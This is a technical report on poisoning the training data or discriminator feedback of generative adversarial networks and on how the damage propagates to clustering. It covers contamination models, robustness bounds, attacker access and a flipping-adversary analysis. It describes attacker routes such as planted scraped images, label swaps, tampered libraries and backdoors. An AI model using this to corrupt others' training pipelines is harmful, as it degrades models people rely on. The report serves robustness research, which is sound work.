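# Data poisoning of generative adversarial networks and its effect on clustering

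## How GANs learn, how clustering is scored, and what an attacker can alter

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that produces new samples, most often images, resembling its training data. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random input, called the latent code, into synthetic samples. The discriminator scores samples as real or generated, and its scores guide the generator's training. Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data, or of the training process, to change what a model learns. Clustering sorts unlabelled data into groups of similar items. Some clustering methods use a GAN to produce synthetic data or, as in ClusterGAN, to assign items to groups, so poisoning the GAN may make the groups less accurate. The size of this effect must largely be inferred, because no published experiment seems to have poisoned a GAN and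 then measured the accuracy of the resulting clusters.

GANs no longer lead image generation. *Setting-Matched and Semantics-Scaled Benchmarking of One-Step Generative Models* (2026) dates the dominance of diffusion models, which start from noise and remove it bit by bit, to 2020. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) reports that early diffusion models needed hundreds of successive network evaluations per image. A GAN needs only one, so researchers still build GANs for one-step generation, where speed matters. *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs* (2026) presents transformer-based GANs as efficient and competitive in that setting, but acknowledges that GANs have often scaled less well than their rivals. Newer diffusion variants that also work in one or a few steps now compete with them.

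### One round of training

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the method and set out its training loop. One round runs as follows.

1. The training program draws a small batch of latent codes and passes them through the generator, which gives a batch of synthetic samples.
2. It draws a batch of the same size from the training set.
3. The discriminator gives every sample in both batches a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the sample came from the training set. The program then adjusts the discriminator's weights so that these numbers rise for training samples and fall for synthetic ones.
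4. The program holds the discriminator fixed, generates a fresh synthetic batch and scores it. It traces back through the discriminator how each score would change if the sample changed slightly, and adjusts the generator's weights so that the scores rise.

The round then repeats many thousands of times. Step 3 can run several times before each step 4, although Goodfellow and colleagues ran it once per round, which takes the least computation.

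The generator never receives a training sample. It learns about the data only through the gradient in step 4, which is the direction in which a small change would raise the discriminator's score. An attacker can therefore alter what the generator learns by corrupting either the discriminator's training data or the gradient itself.

Written as a formula, the contest is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[\log(1-D(x))]$$

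where $P$ is the distribution of the training data (honest data, for now), $G$ is the distribution of the generator's output and $D(x)$ is the discriminator's score for sample $x$. The discriminator's weights move to make the sum large and the generator's to make it small.

For a fixed generator the best possible discriminator has a simple form. At any point $x$ the sum contributes $P(x)\log D(x) + G(x)\log(1-D(x))$. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(x)$ to zero gives

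$$D^*(x) = \frac{P(x)}{P(x)+G(x)}$$

The ideal discriminator gives a score of 0.75 where training images are three times as common as generated ones, and 0.5 where the two are equally common. Goodfellow and colleagues put this discriminator back into the objective and obtained $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $P$ and $G$, a measure of difference that is zero only when two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore lowest when $G = P$, where the generator exactly reproduces the distribution of its training data, whatever that data is.

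The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its optimum in every round. Real networks meet neither condition, as Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge, and theoretical claims about poisoned GANs that start from the optimal discriminator have the same limitation. Early in training, the discriminator can reject synthetic samples so confidently that $\log(1-D)$ flattens out and gives the generator almost no gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues recommend maximising $\log D$ for the generator's step instead. A generator can also map many different latent codes to nearly the same output, a failure known as mode collapse, which leaves whole groups of the training data missing from the output. Because mode collapse can happen without an attacker, attributing a missing group to poisoning requires showing that the same GAN keeps the group when it trains on clean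 data.

### The Wasserstein version

When $P$ and $G$ do not overlap, the Jensen–Shannon divergence stays at its maximum no matter how far apart they are. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, illustrate the problem with training data on one vertical line and the generator's output on another, a distance $\theta$ away. The divergence equals $\log 2$ for every nonzero $\theta$, so moving the second line closer does not reduce it, and the generator has no gradient to learn from.

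They replaced the divergence with the Wasserstein-1 or earth-mover distance. Picture each distribution as a pile of earth: the distance is the least work that turns one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times how far it travels. For the parallel lines it equals $|\theta|$, which shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other. Computing the distance directly is impractical, so a network estimates it through an equivalent form:

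$$W(P,G) = \max_{f} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x\sim G}[f(x)]$$

Here $f$ may be any function whose value changes by at most one unit per unit of distance between samples. A network representing $f$ replaces the discriminator and outputs a score that can be any real number, rather than a probability. Because it does not learn to classify, Arjovsky and colleagues call it a critic, as does *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017). To limit how quickly the critic's output can change, Arjovsky and colleagues clipped each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01 after every update, a method they called "clearly terrible" but simple. They also updated the critic five times for each generator update. A well-trained critic still gives a usable gradient where an ordinary discriminator's gradient is close to zero.

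### Fréchet Inception Distance

Most GAN experiments report the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced. They passed the training images and 50,000 generated images through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained beforehand, and took the numbers from its last pooling layer as a description of each image. For each of the two sets they computed the mean of these descriptions ($m_w$ for the training images, $m$ for the generated ones) and their covariance ($C_w$ and $C$), and then

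$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m-m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2(CC_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower means more alike. The formula is an exact distance only if the descriptions follow a Gaussian distribution, which Heusel and colleagues assume.

To test how FID responds to contaminated data, they replaced 25%, 50% and then 75% of the images in CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, with pictures of assorted objects from the ImageNet collection. FID rose at each step. They trained no GAN in this test. It shows that FID rises when many of the images are foreign, but not how much it would change if a few per cent of the images were poison that resembled the honest data.

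FID also depends on the reference set. Heusel and colleagues compared generated images with the training images, which is reasonable when the training images are clean. If an attacker has altered them, a GAN that reproduces the poisoned data accurately will score well against its own training set, and FID can reveal the problem only with a clean reference set. Even then, a small change in how often one group appears may barely shift the overall mean and covariance but still change how the images cluster.

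### Two clustering algorithms and three scores

Clustering methods find groups from the distances between data points, according to the review *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023). In k-means, a common algorithm, the user chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ provisional centres. It assigns every point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Because every point in a cluster affects the average, a few extreme points can pull the centre away from the bulk of the cluster.

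The single-linkage algorithm starts with every point as its own cluster. It repeatedly merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other, until the desired number of clusters remains or the gaps exceed a chosen limit. Because the merge depends only on the closest members, a thin trail of points between two large groups can join them even when nearly all of their members are far apart.

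To score a clustering, researchers compare it with the true classes, which the algorithm did not have. Clustering accuracy (ACC) is the share of points in the right group under the best one-to-one matching of clusters to classes:

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \max_{m} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i = m(c_i)]$$

where $n$ is the number of points, $y_i$ is the true class of point $i$, $c_i$ is its cluster and $m$ runs over all the ways of pairing clusters with classes. The matching is necessary because cluster names are arbitrary.

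Suppose ten images of handwritten digits contain five 3s, three 5s and two 8s. An algorithm puts four 3s and one 5 into cluster A, one 3 and two 5s into cluster B, and both 8s into cluster C. The best matching pairs A with 3, B with 5 and C with 8. Under this matching, 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 images are correct, so ACC is 0.8. If A were paired with 5 and B with 3 instead, only four would be correct.

Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures how much knowing a point's cluster reduces uncertainty about its class. It divides the mutual information between clusters and classes by the average of their entropies (some authors use another kind of average). NMI is 0 when the clusters carry no information about the classes and 1 when the two groupings match exactly.

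The adjusted Rand index (ARI) works with pairs of points. It counts the pairs that share both a cluster and a class, subtracts the count that chance would produce, and divides by the largest value this difference could take:

$$\mathrm{ARI} = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{expected}}{\text{maximum} - \text{expected}}$$

A random grouping scores about 0, and a grouping worse than chance falls below it.

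For the ten digits, NMI is 0.57 and ARI is 0.38. The ARI is low because only 8 of the 45 possible pairs share both a cluster and a class, while a perfect grouping would have 14 and chance would give about 4.4. A drop of 0.1 in one score therefore cannot be used to predict the drop in another, and results from papers that report different scores cannot be compared directly.

ACC also weights classes by size. If a class that makes up 1% of the data is merged into a neighbouring cluster and nothing else changes, ACC falls by about 0.01, which is easy to mistake for ordinary variation between runs. All three scores require true labels, so someone clustering unlabelled data can't use them to detect when the clusters are wrong.

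### What an attacker may control

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attackers by what they control and what they know. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing beyond what an ordinary user can observe, and a grey-box attacker is somewhere in between. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Generative Models on Data*, a survey of attacks on GANs (Sun, Zhu and colleagues), uses slightly different categories. Its white-box attacker knows the model's parameters, and anyone with access to the training data and algorithm counts as an internal attacker.

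Control over some of the training samples is probably the easiest kind of access for an attacker to get. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists the routes: open datasets, web scraping, outside data vendors, and federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model, each using their own data. An attacker who posts images where a scraper will collect them needs no access to the rest of the training set. The share of the set that the attacker controls is the contamination fraction, $\varepsilon$, so 50 planted images in a set of 1,000 make $\varepsilon = 0.05$. An attacker needs little knowledge to do crude damage. Shifting one chosen feature without changing the others requires a fair idea of what the honest data looks like, and of how large the set is, to judge how many images to plant. Sun and colleagues reckon that editing samples already in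 the set requires full access to the training data.

The original GAN design uses no labels, so relabelling its training images has no effect. A conditional GAN takes a class label along with the latent code, so false labels teach the generator to produce images of the wrong class for a given label. A paid annotator could swap labels, as could a vendor who supplies both images and labels. The attacker has to know the labelling scheme and, to get a swap past a casual inspection, which classes look alike. Researchers also use labels to compute ACC, and altering those changes the score but not the clusters.

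The discriminator's feedback is an unusual target because both networks in an ordinary GAN run in the same program, and anyone who can tamper with one can usually tamper with the other. A realistic way to attack the feedback alone has to be inferred from more general attacks. Vassilev and colleagues describe attackers who send malicious updates to a federated model, and others who alter source code, including the open-source libraries on which a training program depends. Either kind of attacker could reach the discriminator alone if the software computes its scores in a separate component. This could also happen if one party holds the data, runs the discriminator and returns only gradients to a second party that owns the generator. The attacker must know what form of feedback the generator's training expects. Steering the output towards a particular result also requires examining the generated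 samples as they arrive. Inspecting the training data would not reveal the attack, because the data is unaltered.

An attacker can control the whole training run when a customer without the necessary computers pays someone else to train the model, or downloads a finished generator from a stranger. Whoever runs the training has white-box knowledge and can change the data, the objective or the weights. They can also plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only on a chosen trigger. Sun and colleagues call corruption of the learning algorithm the most dangerous scenario. The attacker may still not know how the customer will test the delivered model.

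### Attacks that are easy to confuse with poisoning a GAN

Poisoning happens during training and changes the model. What Vassilev and colleagues call evasion attacks leave the trained model unchanged and manipulate its input, which for a GAN is the latent code. Sun and colleagues describe an attack by Pasquini and colleagues that searches for a latent code from which a clean generator produces an image of the attacker's choice, while keeping the code's statistics close to those of an ordinary random draw. The generator's weights do not change, so users who supply random codes still get normal output. After a poisoning attack, these users get altered output too, unless the poison planted a backdoor. A backdoor attacker acts both during training and later, when supplying the trigger, but this report treats backdoors as poisoning because the training has changed the model.

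The phrase "GAN-based poisoning" can also cause confusion, because it usually means poisoning *with* a GAN. The attacker trains a GAN to produce convincing bad data, and the GAN works as intended. The attacker then feeds that data to a different model, which is the one harmed. Zhao and colleagues include such generative methods among the ways to produce poisoned data that looks legitimate. VagueGAN, from *A GAN-Based Data Poisoning Attack Against Federated Learning Systems and Its Countermeasure* (2024), generates plausible but noisy samples that degrade a federated learning system. pGAN also generates poisoned data for other models.

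Here the GAN is the target of the attack, and much less has been written about that. Mohus and Li reviewed 86 papers on attacks against unsupervised learning, which works without labels, and found that attacks on GANs mostly targeted privacy, for instance by working out whether a given record was in the training data.

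## Theory: what a GAN learns from contaminated data

An attacker who plants samples in a GAN's training set changes the distribution that the GAN learns to copy. The standard description of such a set goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who proposed it in 1964. Each training sample comes from the clean distribution $P$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and otherwise from the poison distribution $Q$, which the attacker may choose freely. The training data then follow the mixture

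$$M = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

and nothing in the data marks which samples are which.

### An ideal GAN reproduces the poison

The proof that an ideal GAN copies its training distribution makes no use of the data being honest. Put $M$ where $P$ stood, and the generator's objective under the best discriminator becomes

$$-\log 4 + 2\,\mathrm{JS}(M,G)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so the one optimum is $G = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$. The Wasserstein distance, like the divergence, is zero only for identical distributions, so a GAN with an ideal critic ends in the same place. If 50 of 1,000 training images are poison, 5% of the generator's output will be poison too.

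In a region that contains poison but no honest data, the discriminator's ideal score is $\varepsilon Q(x)/(\varepsilon Q(x)+G(x))$, which is close to 1 as long as the generator rarely produces such samples. These high scores lead the generator to produce more samples there until $G(x) = \varepsilon Q(x)$, where the score has fallen to 0.5. The attack therefore works even when training succeeds, and better training makes the copy of the poison more exact. At the end, the discriminator gives 0.5 everywhere and the objective equals $-\log 4$, just as it would after training on clean data, so someone watching the training loss would see nothing unusual.

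Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, state the same result in terms of counts: the generator should produce clean and planted samples in the same proportions as the training set. For a conditional GAN the argument applies to each label separately, which can help the attacker a good deal. Suppose the 50 planted images all carry the label "7" and the set contains 95 clean 7s. Then 50 of the 145 images with that label are poison, so about 34% of what the ideal generator produces for "7" will be poison, although $\varepsilon$ is only 0.05.

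### How far the training distribution moves

Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event $A$. For the clean and the contaminated data,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,M) = \max_A |P(A)-M(A)| = \max_A \varepsilon\,|P(A)-Q(A)| = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

TV never exceeds 1, so no choice of poison can move the training distribution by more than $\varepsilon$ on this measure.

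The Wasserstein-1 distance $W$ scales in the same way. For any function $f$ that its dual form allows,

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_M[f] = \mathbb{E}_P[f]-(1-\varepsilon)\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_Q[f] = \varepsilon\left(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q[f]\right)$$

Taking the maximum over $f$ on both sides gives $W(P,M) = \varepsilon\,W(P,Q)$ if $P$ and $Q$ have finite means. This distance has no fixed upper bound, because the attacker can place $Q$ as far from $P$ as the data format allows.

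A small example shows how differently the measures behave. Suppose the honest data are two equal point masses at −2 and +2, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The attacker puts all the poison at a single point, either 6 or 20. The contaminated data then have 45% of their mass at −2, 45% at +2 and 10% at the poison.

TV is 0.1 in both cases, because the poison lies where there is no honest data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their average. When the poison and the honest data do not overlap, it works out as

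$$\mathrm{JS}(P,M) = \tfrac12\left[-\log\left(1-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\right) + (1-\varepsilon)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon/2} + \varepsilon\log 2\right]$$

which is about 0.036 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The location of the poison appears nowhere in the formula. For $W$, a tenth of the honest mass has to travel to the poison, half of it from each point. With the poison at 6 the work is 0.05 × 8 + 0.05 × 4 = 0.6. With the poison at 20 it is 0.05 × 22 + 0.05 × 18 = 2.0.

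The last column of the table adds a case in which the attacker plants copies of an honest value, +2.

| | Poison at 6 | Poison at 20 | Poison at +2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (nats) | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.001 |
| Wasserstein-1 distance | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Mean of the training data | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |

With the poison at +2, every sample looks genuine and only the proportions change, from 50:50 to 45:55. All the distances are small, and an ideal GAN still learns the new proportions. (What k-means does with the points at 6 and 20 is a matter for a later section.)

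The distances also measure how much the objective would improve if a generator that produced only clean data also began to produce the poison. For the original GAN, the improvement is twice the divergence, about 0.07, however far away the poison lies. For a Wasserstein GAN, it grows with distance. In theory, the Wasserstein objective therefore rewards copying distant poison more strongly, but experiments are needed to show whether trained networks behave this way.

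### A generator that can only shift its output

Real generators can't produce every distribution. An extreme case is the location model, whose distribution has a fixed shape that training can only shift. Suppose the generator outputs $\eta-2$ or $\eta+2$ with equal probability, and training adjusts only $\eta$. On clean data, the correct value is $\eta = 0$.

Now train it with a linear critic, $f(x) = wx$ with $|w| \le 1$, on data whose poison lies at distance $d$ to the right of 0. The honest data average 0, so the training data average $\varepsilon d$. The critic's best value is

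$$\max_{|w|\le 1} w\left(\mathbb{E}_M[x]-\mathbb{E}_G[x]\right) = |\varepsilon d-\eta|$$

and the generator makes this zero by moving to $\eta = \varepsilon d$. With poison at 6, its two outputs become −1.4 and 2.6. With poison at 20 they become 0 and 4, values that occur nowhere in the training set. Poison at 2,000 would shift them by 200. An unrestricted generator would still have got 90% of its samples right, whereas this one gets every sample wrong without producing any poison.

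The fault lies with the critic. Suppose the critic may be any function that the dual form allows, so that the generator minimises the true Wasserstein distance. In one dimension the cheapest way to turn one pile of earth into another keeps the earth in order from left to right. For $d$ above 2, matching the output to the training data in this order gives

$$W(M,G) = 0.85\,|\eta| + 0.05\,|\eta-4| + 0.1\,|\eta-(d-2)|$$

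Here 85% of the generated mass is matched to the nearest honest point, 5% must move from the left point to the right one, and 10% must move to the poison. A small step of size $s$ to the right of $\eta = 0$ reduces the distance by at most $0.15s$ for the mass that must move and adds $0.85s$ for the rest. The minimum therefore stays at $\eta = 0$ for any $d$, even though the distance there grows from 0.6 with poison at 6 to 2.0 with poison at 20. The linear critic makes the generator track the mean of the data, which one extreme value can shift by any amount, while the full critic makes it behave more like a median.

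Wu, Ding and colleagues (2020) prove a version of this for one-dimensional Gaussian data in *On Minimax Optimality of GANs for Robust Mean Estimation*. If the poison sits at a single point and $\varepsilon$ is small enough, the location error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon$. The protection weakened in their simulations with more dimensions. The error grew in proportion to $\sqrt{p}\,\varepsilon$ for $p$ dimensions, which is $10\varepsilon$ when $p = 100$.

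The original GAN has the same weakness if its discriminator is too simple. In *Robust Estimation and Generative Adversarial Nets*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained a generator that adds a learned number to Gaussian noise. The data were 80% clean, centred on 1, and 20% poison, centred on a point $t$ that they moved steadily away. When the discriminator had no hidden layer, the learned number settled close to the overall mean, $0.8 + 0.2t$, so it drifted without limit as $t$ grew. (The paper prints the two coefficients the wrong way round.) With one hidden layer, the learned number rose at first as $t$ moved away, then came back to 1.

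They explain this by treating the discriminator as logistic regression on features $h(x)$ of the sample, so that $D(x) = \mathrm{sigmoid}(w\cdot h(x))$. At $w = 0$ it gives every sample 0.5. The objective is concave in $w$, and its slope at $w = 0$ is half the difference between the average features of the training data and those of the generated data. When the two averages match, the slope is zero, so $w = 0$ is optimal and the discriminator can do no better than guess. Without a hidden layer, the features are the coordinates of $x$, so training can stop as soon as the means match. A hidden layer supplies nonlinear features whose averages the generator cannot match just by shifting its output.

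### Discriminators that limit the damage

Some training objectives limit the harm that poison can do. If the generator can produce $P$ exactly and training finds the generator closest to $M$ in total variation, then the chosen generator is at least as close to $M$ as $P$ is, which is within $\varepsilon$. By the triangle inequality, it is within $2\varepsilon$ of $P$, whatever the attacker planted. For example, two Gaussians with unit variance are within 0.2 of each other only if their centres are less than about 0.51 apart. If $P$ and the generator's output are both such Gaussians, poison making up 10% of the data can shift the generator by at most about half a standard deviation.

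The argument also works for the original GAN, because the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence obeys the triangle inequality, as *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) notes. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the divergence between $M$ and $P$ is at most 0.036 for any poison, so the divergence between the generator and $P$ is at most four times that, or 0.144. For unit Gaussians, this allows a shift of about 1.2. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the allowed shift falls only in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The argument gives no fixed bound for the Wasserstein distance, since $W(P,M)$ can be arbitrarily large.

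Wang and Tan (2021), in *Tractable and Near-Optimal Adversarial Algorithms for Robust Estimation in Contaminated Gaussian Models*, prove that the error in estimating a Gaussian's mean and covariance together is at most of order $\varepsilon$ for total variation, and of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for Jensen–Shannon and some related divergences. Their result excludes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which corresponds to ordinary maximum likelihood and is known not to be robust. Both bounds are upper bounds, so they don't prove that a GAN based on Jensen–Shannon does worse than one based on total variation. In Wang and Tan's illustration, with 5% and 10% poison in ten dimensions, the two kinds of GAN performed about equally well. The poison formed a cluster in one corner of the space and produced no obvious outliers in any single coordinate. For methods that estimated the covariance one pair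 of coordinates at a time, the cluster pulled the estimates towards it.

So far the discriminator has been ideal and the data unlimited. Gao and colleagues removed both assumptions. They proved that with probability close to 1, for every possible $Q$,

$$\|\hat\eta-\theta\|^2 \le C\max\left(\frac{p}{n},\ \varepsilon^2\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the true centre, $\hat\eta$ the learned one, $n$ the number of training samples and $C$ a constant. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second is the effect of the poison, and more data won't reduce it. Earlier statistical work had shown that no method can improve on this order in the worst case.

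The theorem assumes that the honest data are Gaussian with independent coordinates of unit variance, and that the generator can only shift a Gaussian of that shape. The discriminator must have one hidden layer with a bounded activation, such as a sigmoid, so a sample at distance 2,000 can affect its score hardly more than one at distance 20. The absolute values of its output weights must sum to no more than roughly $\sqrt{p/n}+\varepsilon$. Both $p/n$ and $\varepsilon$ must be small, and training must find the global optimum. A further theorem allows the generator to learn the spread and shape of the data too, and covers distributions with tails so heavy that they have no mean, but its guarantee still covers only the estimate of the centre.

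The limit on the output weights is the condition most open to dispute, because it depends on $\varepsilon$, which the person training the GAN seldom knows. Gao and colleagues regard it as a device for the proof and found that their experiments worked without it. Wang and Tan discuss a follow-up paper that uses the same device to estimate covariances. They point out that the paper's proof works even for a divergence that is not robust when minimised without constraints. Some of the guaranteed protection therefore seems to come from constraining the discriminator, and might be lost in a GAN that doesn't do so.

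Wu and colleagues extended the guarantee to a wider family of GANs and tested several of them on 50,000 samples with 100 dimensions and $\varepsilon = 0.2$. The table gives the errors for an original GAN, a GAN based on total variation, and the plain average, whose error is $\varepsilon$ times the distance of the poison's centre.

| Distance of poison from true centre | Error of plain average | Jensen–Shannon GAN | Total variation GAN |
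|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 0.07 | 8.49 |
| 30 | 6.0 | 0.07 | 7.39 |

The Jensen–Shannon GAN's error is not far above the sampling error of about 0.045 when the poison is distant, but the GAN does no better than the plain average when the poison is at distance 1 or 2. A filtering algorithm designed for contaminated data did no better at those distances either, with an error of 0.40 at distance 2. An attacker who knows this would keep the poison close to the honest data and accept a small shift that is hard to prevent.

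The right-hand column shows what can happen when training misses the optimum. A GAN based on total variation is in theory as robust as any, but with poison at distance 10, its generator ended up most of the way to the poison. Gao and colleagues traced the failure in one dimension, with honest data centred on 1 and poison on 10. Their discriminator was a single sigmoid whose slope can be positive or negative. If the slope starts out positive, the discriminator gives higher scores to samples further to the right, so the generator moves right. Once the generator has passed the honest data, the best slope is negative. But by then the slope has grown large and positive, and small gradient steps only increase it, so the generator keeps moving right.

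Other restrictions on the discriminator can weaken the protection. Wu and colleagues analysed the MMD-GAN, which limits its discriminator to smooth functions built from Gaussian bumps. Even with unlimited data, an attacker can always choose poison that causes an error of order $\sqrt{p}\,\varepsilon$. The worst poison lies at a distance of about $\sqrt{p}$ from the centre, while poison much further away has almost no effect. The MMD-GAN is as accurate as the other GANs on clean data, so a test without poison would not reveal the weakness.

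All these guarantees are for generators that can produce the honest shape and little else. An image generator with millions of weights can also produce the poison, and the less restricted it is, the more its optimum resembles the mixture $M$. The theorems show that a GAN can resist contamination when its designer knows what honest data look like, but they are not evidence that image GANs resist it.

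### Attackers who edit samples instead of adding them

Huber's model covers only planted samples. *Deconstructing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) considers an attacker who can also delete samples, as long as the total variation distance between the clean and altered data stays small. In the two-point example, such an attacker could move 10% of all the data from +2 to 20, leaving 50% at −2 and 40% at +2. For a generator that shifts a Gaussian, the paper gives two GAN designs whose error is the best possible up to a constant.

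Liu and Loh (2021), in *Robust W-GAN-Based Estimation Under Wasserstein Contamination*, allow the attacker to alter every sample slightly, as long as the altered distribution stays within a Wasserstein distance $r$ of the clean one. So $r$ limits the total movement of the data rather than the share of the data altered. This model fits an attacker who adds a faint pattern to every image in a collection.

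With a full critic, the triangle inequality settles the matter quickly. The clean distribution lies within $r$ of the data, the best generator lies at least as close, and so the two are within $2r$ of each other. Their means cannot differ by more than their Wasserstein distance, so the location error is at most $2r$. Liu and Loh prove a bound for finite data and a critic made of a neural network with limited weights:

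$$\|\hat\eta-\theta\| \le C\max\left(2^L\sqrt{p/n},\ r\right)$$

where $L$ is a measure of the critic's depth. The factor $2^L$ makes the bound weaker for deeper critics and tightest for $L = 1$. They also prove that no method can beat an error of order $r$ in the worst case. It is easy to see why. If the attacker moves every sample by the same amount $r$, the result is a perfectly good Gaussian with its centre in the wrong place, and nothing in the data can reveal the change.

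The honest data must again have a known shape, Gaussian in the basic result and elliptical in an extension, and $r$ must be small. The limit on $r$ matters for planted samples because the $r$ they require grows with their distance from the honest data. Poison making up 10% of the two-point data requires an $r$ of 0.6 when placed at 6 and 2.0 when placed at 20, so a guarantee of order $r$ gives little protection against a few extreme outliers. GANs based on robust optimal transport, discussed later among the defences, are designed to address this weakness. Liu and Loh also assume that training finds the best solution, and acknowledge that no theory ensures this for neural networks.

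### Finite data, unstable training and dropped modes

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that besides the limits of real networks, training uses averages over small batches instead of the whole distribution. Both factors affect how much of the poison a GAN learns.

A training set is finite, so an unrestricted generator trained on it to the optimum would reproduce exactly its samples, including the planted images. Goodfellow and colleagues warn that optimising the discriminator fully on finite data leads to overfitting, which is one reason they alternate short updates of the two networks. With small batches, rare poison also appears only intermittently. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a batch holds 64 samples, about 53% of batches contain no poison. The discriminator may partly forget the poison between the batches that contain it, although the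 theory of the optimum does not cover this.

The Wasserstein distance is especially hard to estimate from samples. With $n$ samples in $p$ dimensions, the error shrinks only as $n^{-1/p}$, so halving it in 100 dimensions takes $2^{100}$ times as much data. A critic in practice therefore does not measure the distance in the formula $W(P,M) = \varepsilon W(P,Q)$. The formula is exact for the training distribution but at best a rough guide to the gradients the generator receives.

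Training may also fail to reach the optimum. When the discriminator is a neural network, the generator's and discriminator's objectives both have many local optima, and alternating gradient steps can circle or diverge. *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017) describes a case in which the ideal discriminator outputs exactly 1 for every training sample and 0 for every generated one. Poison far from the clean data makes this separation easier in that region, so the generator could fail to reach the poison because no gradient leads there.

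Mode collapse can help or hurt the attacker. A collapsing generator may leave out a small, isolated group of poisoned images, so the attack fails by accident. But it may instead drop a group of clean images, which does more damage than the mixture formula predicts. Rawat and colleagues had to make planted target images at least 10% of the training data before the generator reproduced them reasonably well, although in theory any share of poison should appear in the output in proportion. At that share, training had become unstable and the ordinary output had suffered.

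## Theory and simulation: a discriminator that returns false feedback

Poisoned data affects the generator only through the discriminator's scores, so an attacker who can change those scores doesn't need to alter the data. *Robust GANs against Dishonest Adversaries* (Xu, Li and Jegelka, 2018) analyzes how changing the scores affects a GAN. It places a function $\psi$ between the two networks, which takes the discriminator's score $y$, a number between 0 and 1, and returns another number in the same range. The generator's training treats this number as the true score. An attacker may have several such functions and pick one at random each time.

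The simplest attacker is the flipping adversary. With probability $\rho$ it applies $\psi(y)=1-y$, which turns a score of 0.2 into 0.8, and otherwise it passes the score on unchanged. Xu and colleagues call an adversary mostly honest if it passes on the true score more than half the time, and a GAN robust if it still learns the data distribution under such an adversary. No GAN could learn from an attacker who replaced every score with random noise.

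The discriminator receives the real training samples and the generator's actual output, with no information about the corruption. Its objective is unchanged, so the ideal discriminator is still $P/(P+G)$. The false scores are used only to update the generator's weights, and that update does not correct for them.

### One update with and without a flip

Suppose the discriminator gives a generated image a score of 0.2. It computes this score as $D = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, where $s$ is an unbounded raw score, so here $s$ is −1.39. The generator's update lowers $\log(1-D)$, whose slope with respect to $s$ is $-D$, or −0.2. For simplicity, assume the update acts on $s$ directly with a step size of 1. Then $s$ rises by 0.2 and the image's score rises to 0.23.

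If the adversary flips the score, the update lowers $\log D$ instead. The slope is now $1-D$, or 0.8, so $s$ falls by 0.8 and the image's true score drops to 0.10. The flipped update goes the wrong way and is four times as large as the honest one. Averaged over many updates, the slope is

$$-(1-\rho)D + \rho(1-D) = \rho - D$$

An image therefore gets worse on average whenever its score is below $\rho$. With $\rho = 0.1$, this affects only images that the discriminator confidently rejects, but early in training these can be nearly all the images.

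The result is different for the loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommend in practice, where the generator maximises $\log D$. The average slope is then $D-(1-\rho)$, which has the wrong sign only for scores above $1-\rho$, so poor images would still improve. The proof by Xu and colleagues concerns the original loss and may overstate the danger to GANs that use this alternative.

### Why the standard objective fails

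A flip turns the ideal score $P/(P+G)$ into $G/(P+G)$. Putting both into the generator's objective, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

$$2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,G) - \log 4 - \rho\left[\mathrm{KL}(P\|G)+\mathrm{KL}(G\|P)\right]$$

Here $\mathrm{KL}(P\|G)$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(P(x)/G(x))$ over the training distribution. It grows without limit as the generator gives less and less probability to something in the data. The Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, so for any $\rho$ above zero the generator can push the objective down to minus infinity by leaving out part of the data altogether. Producing a single image over and over is enough. An exact copy of the data reaches only $-\log 4$. (The main text of the paper gives this value as 0, but its appendix has it right.)

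The last step of the original proof fails under flips because the generator no longer minimises the same quantity that the discriminator has just maximised.

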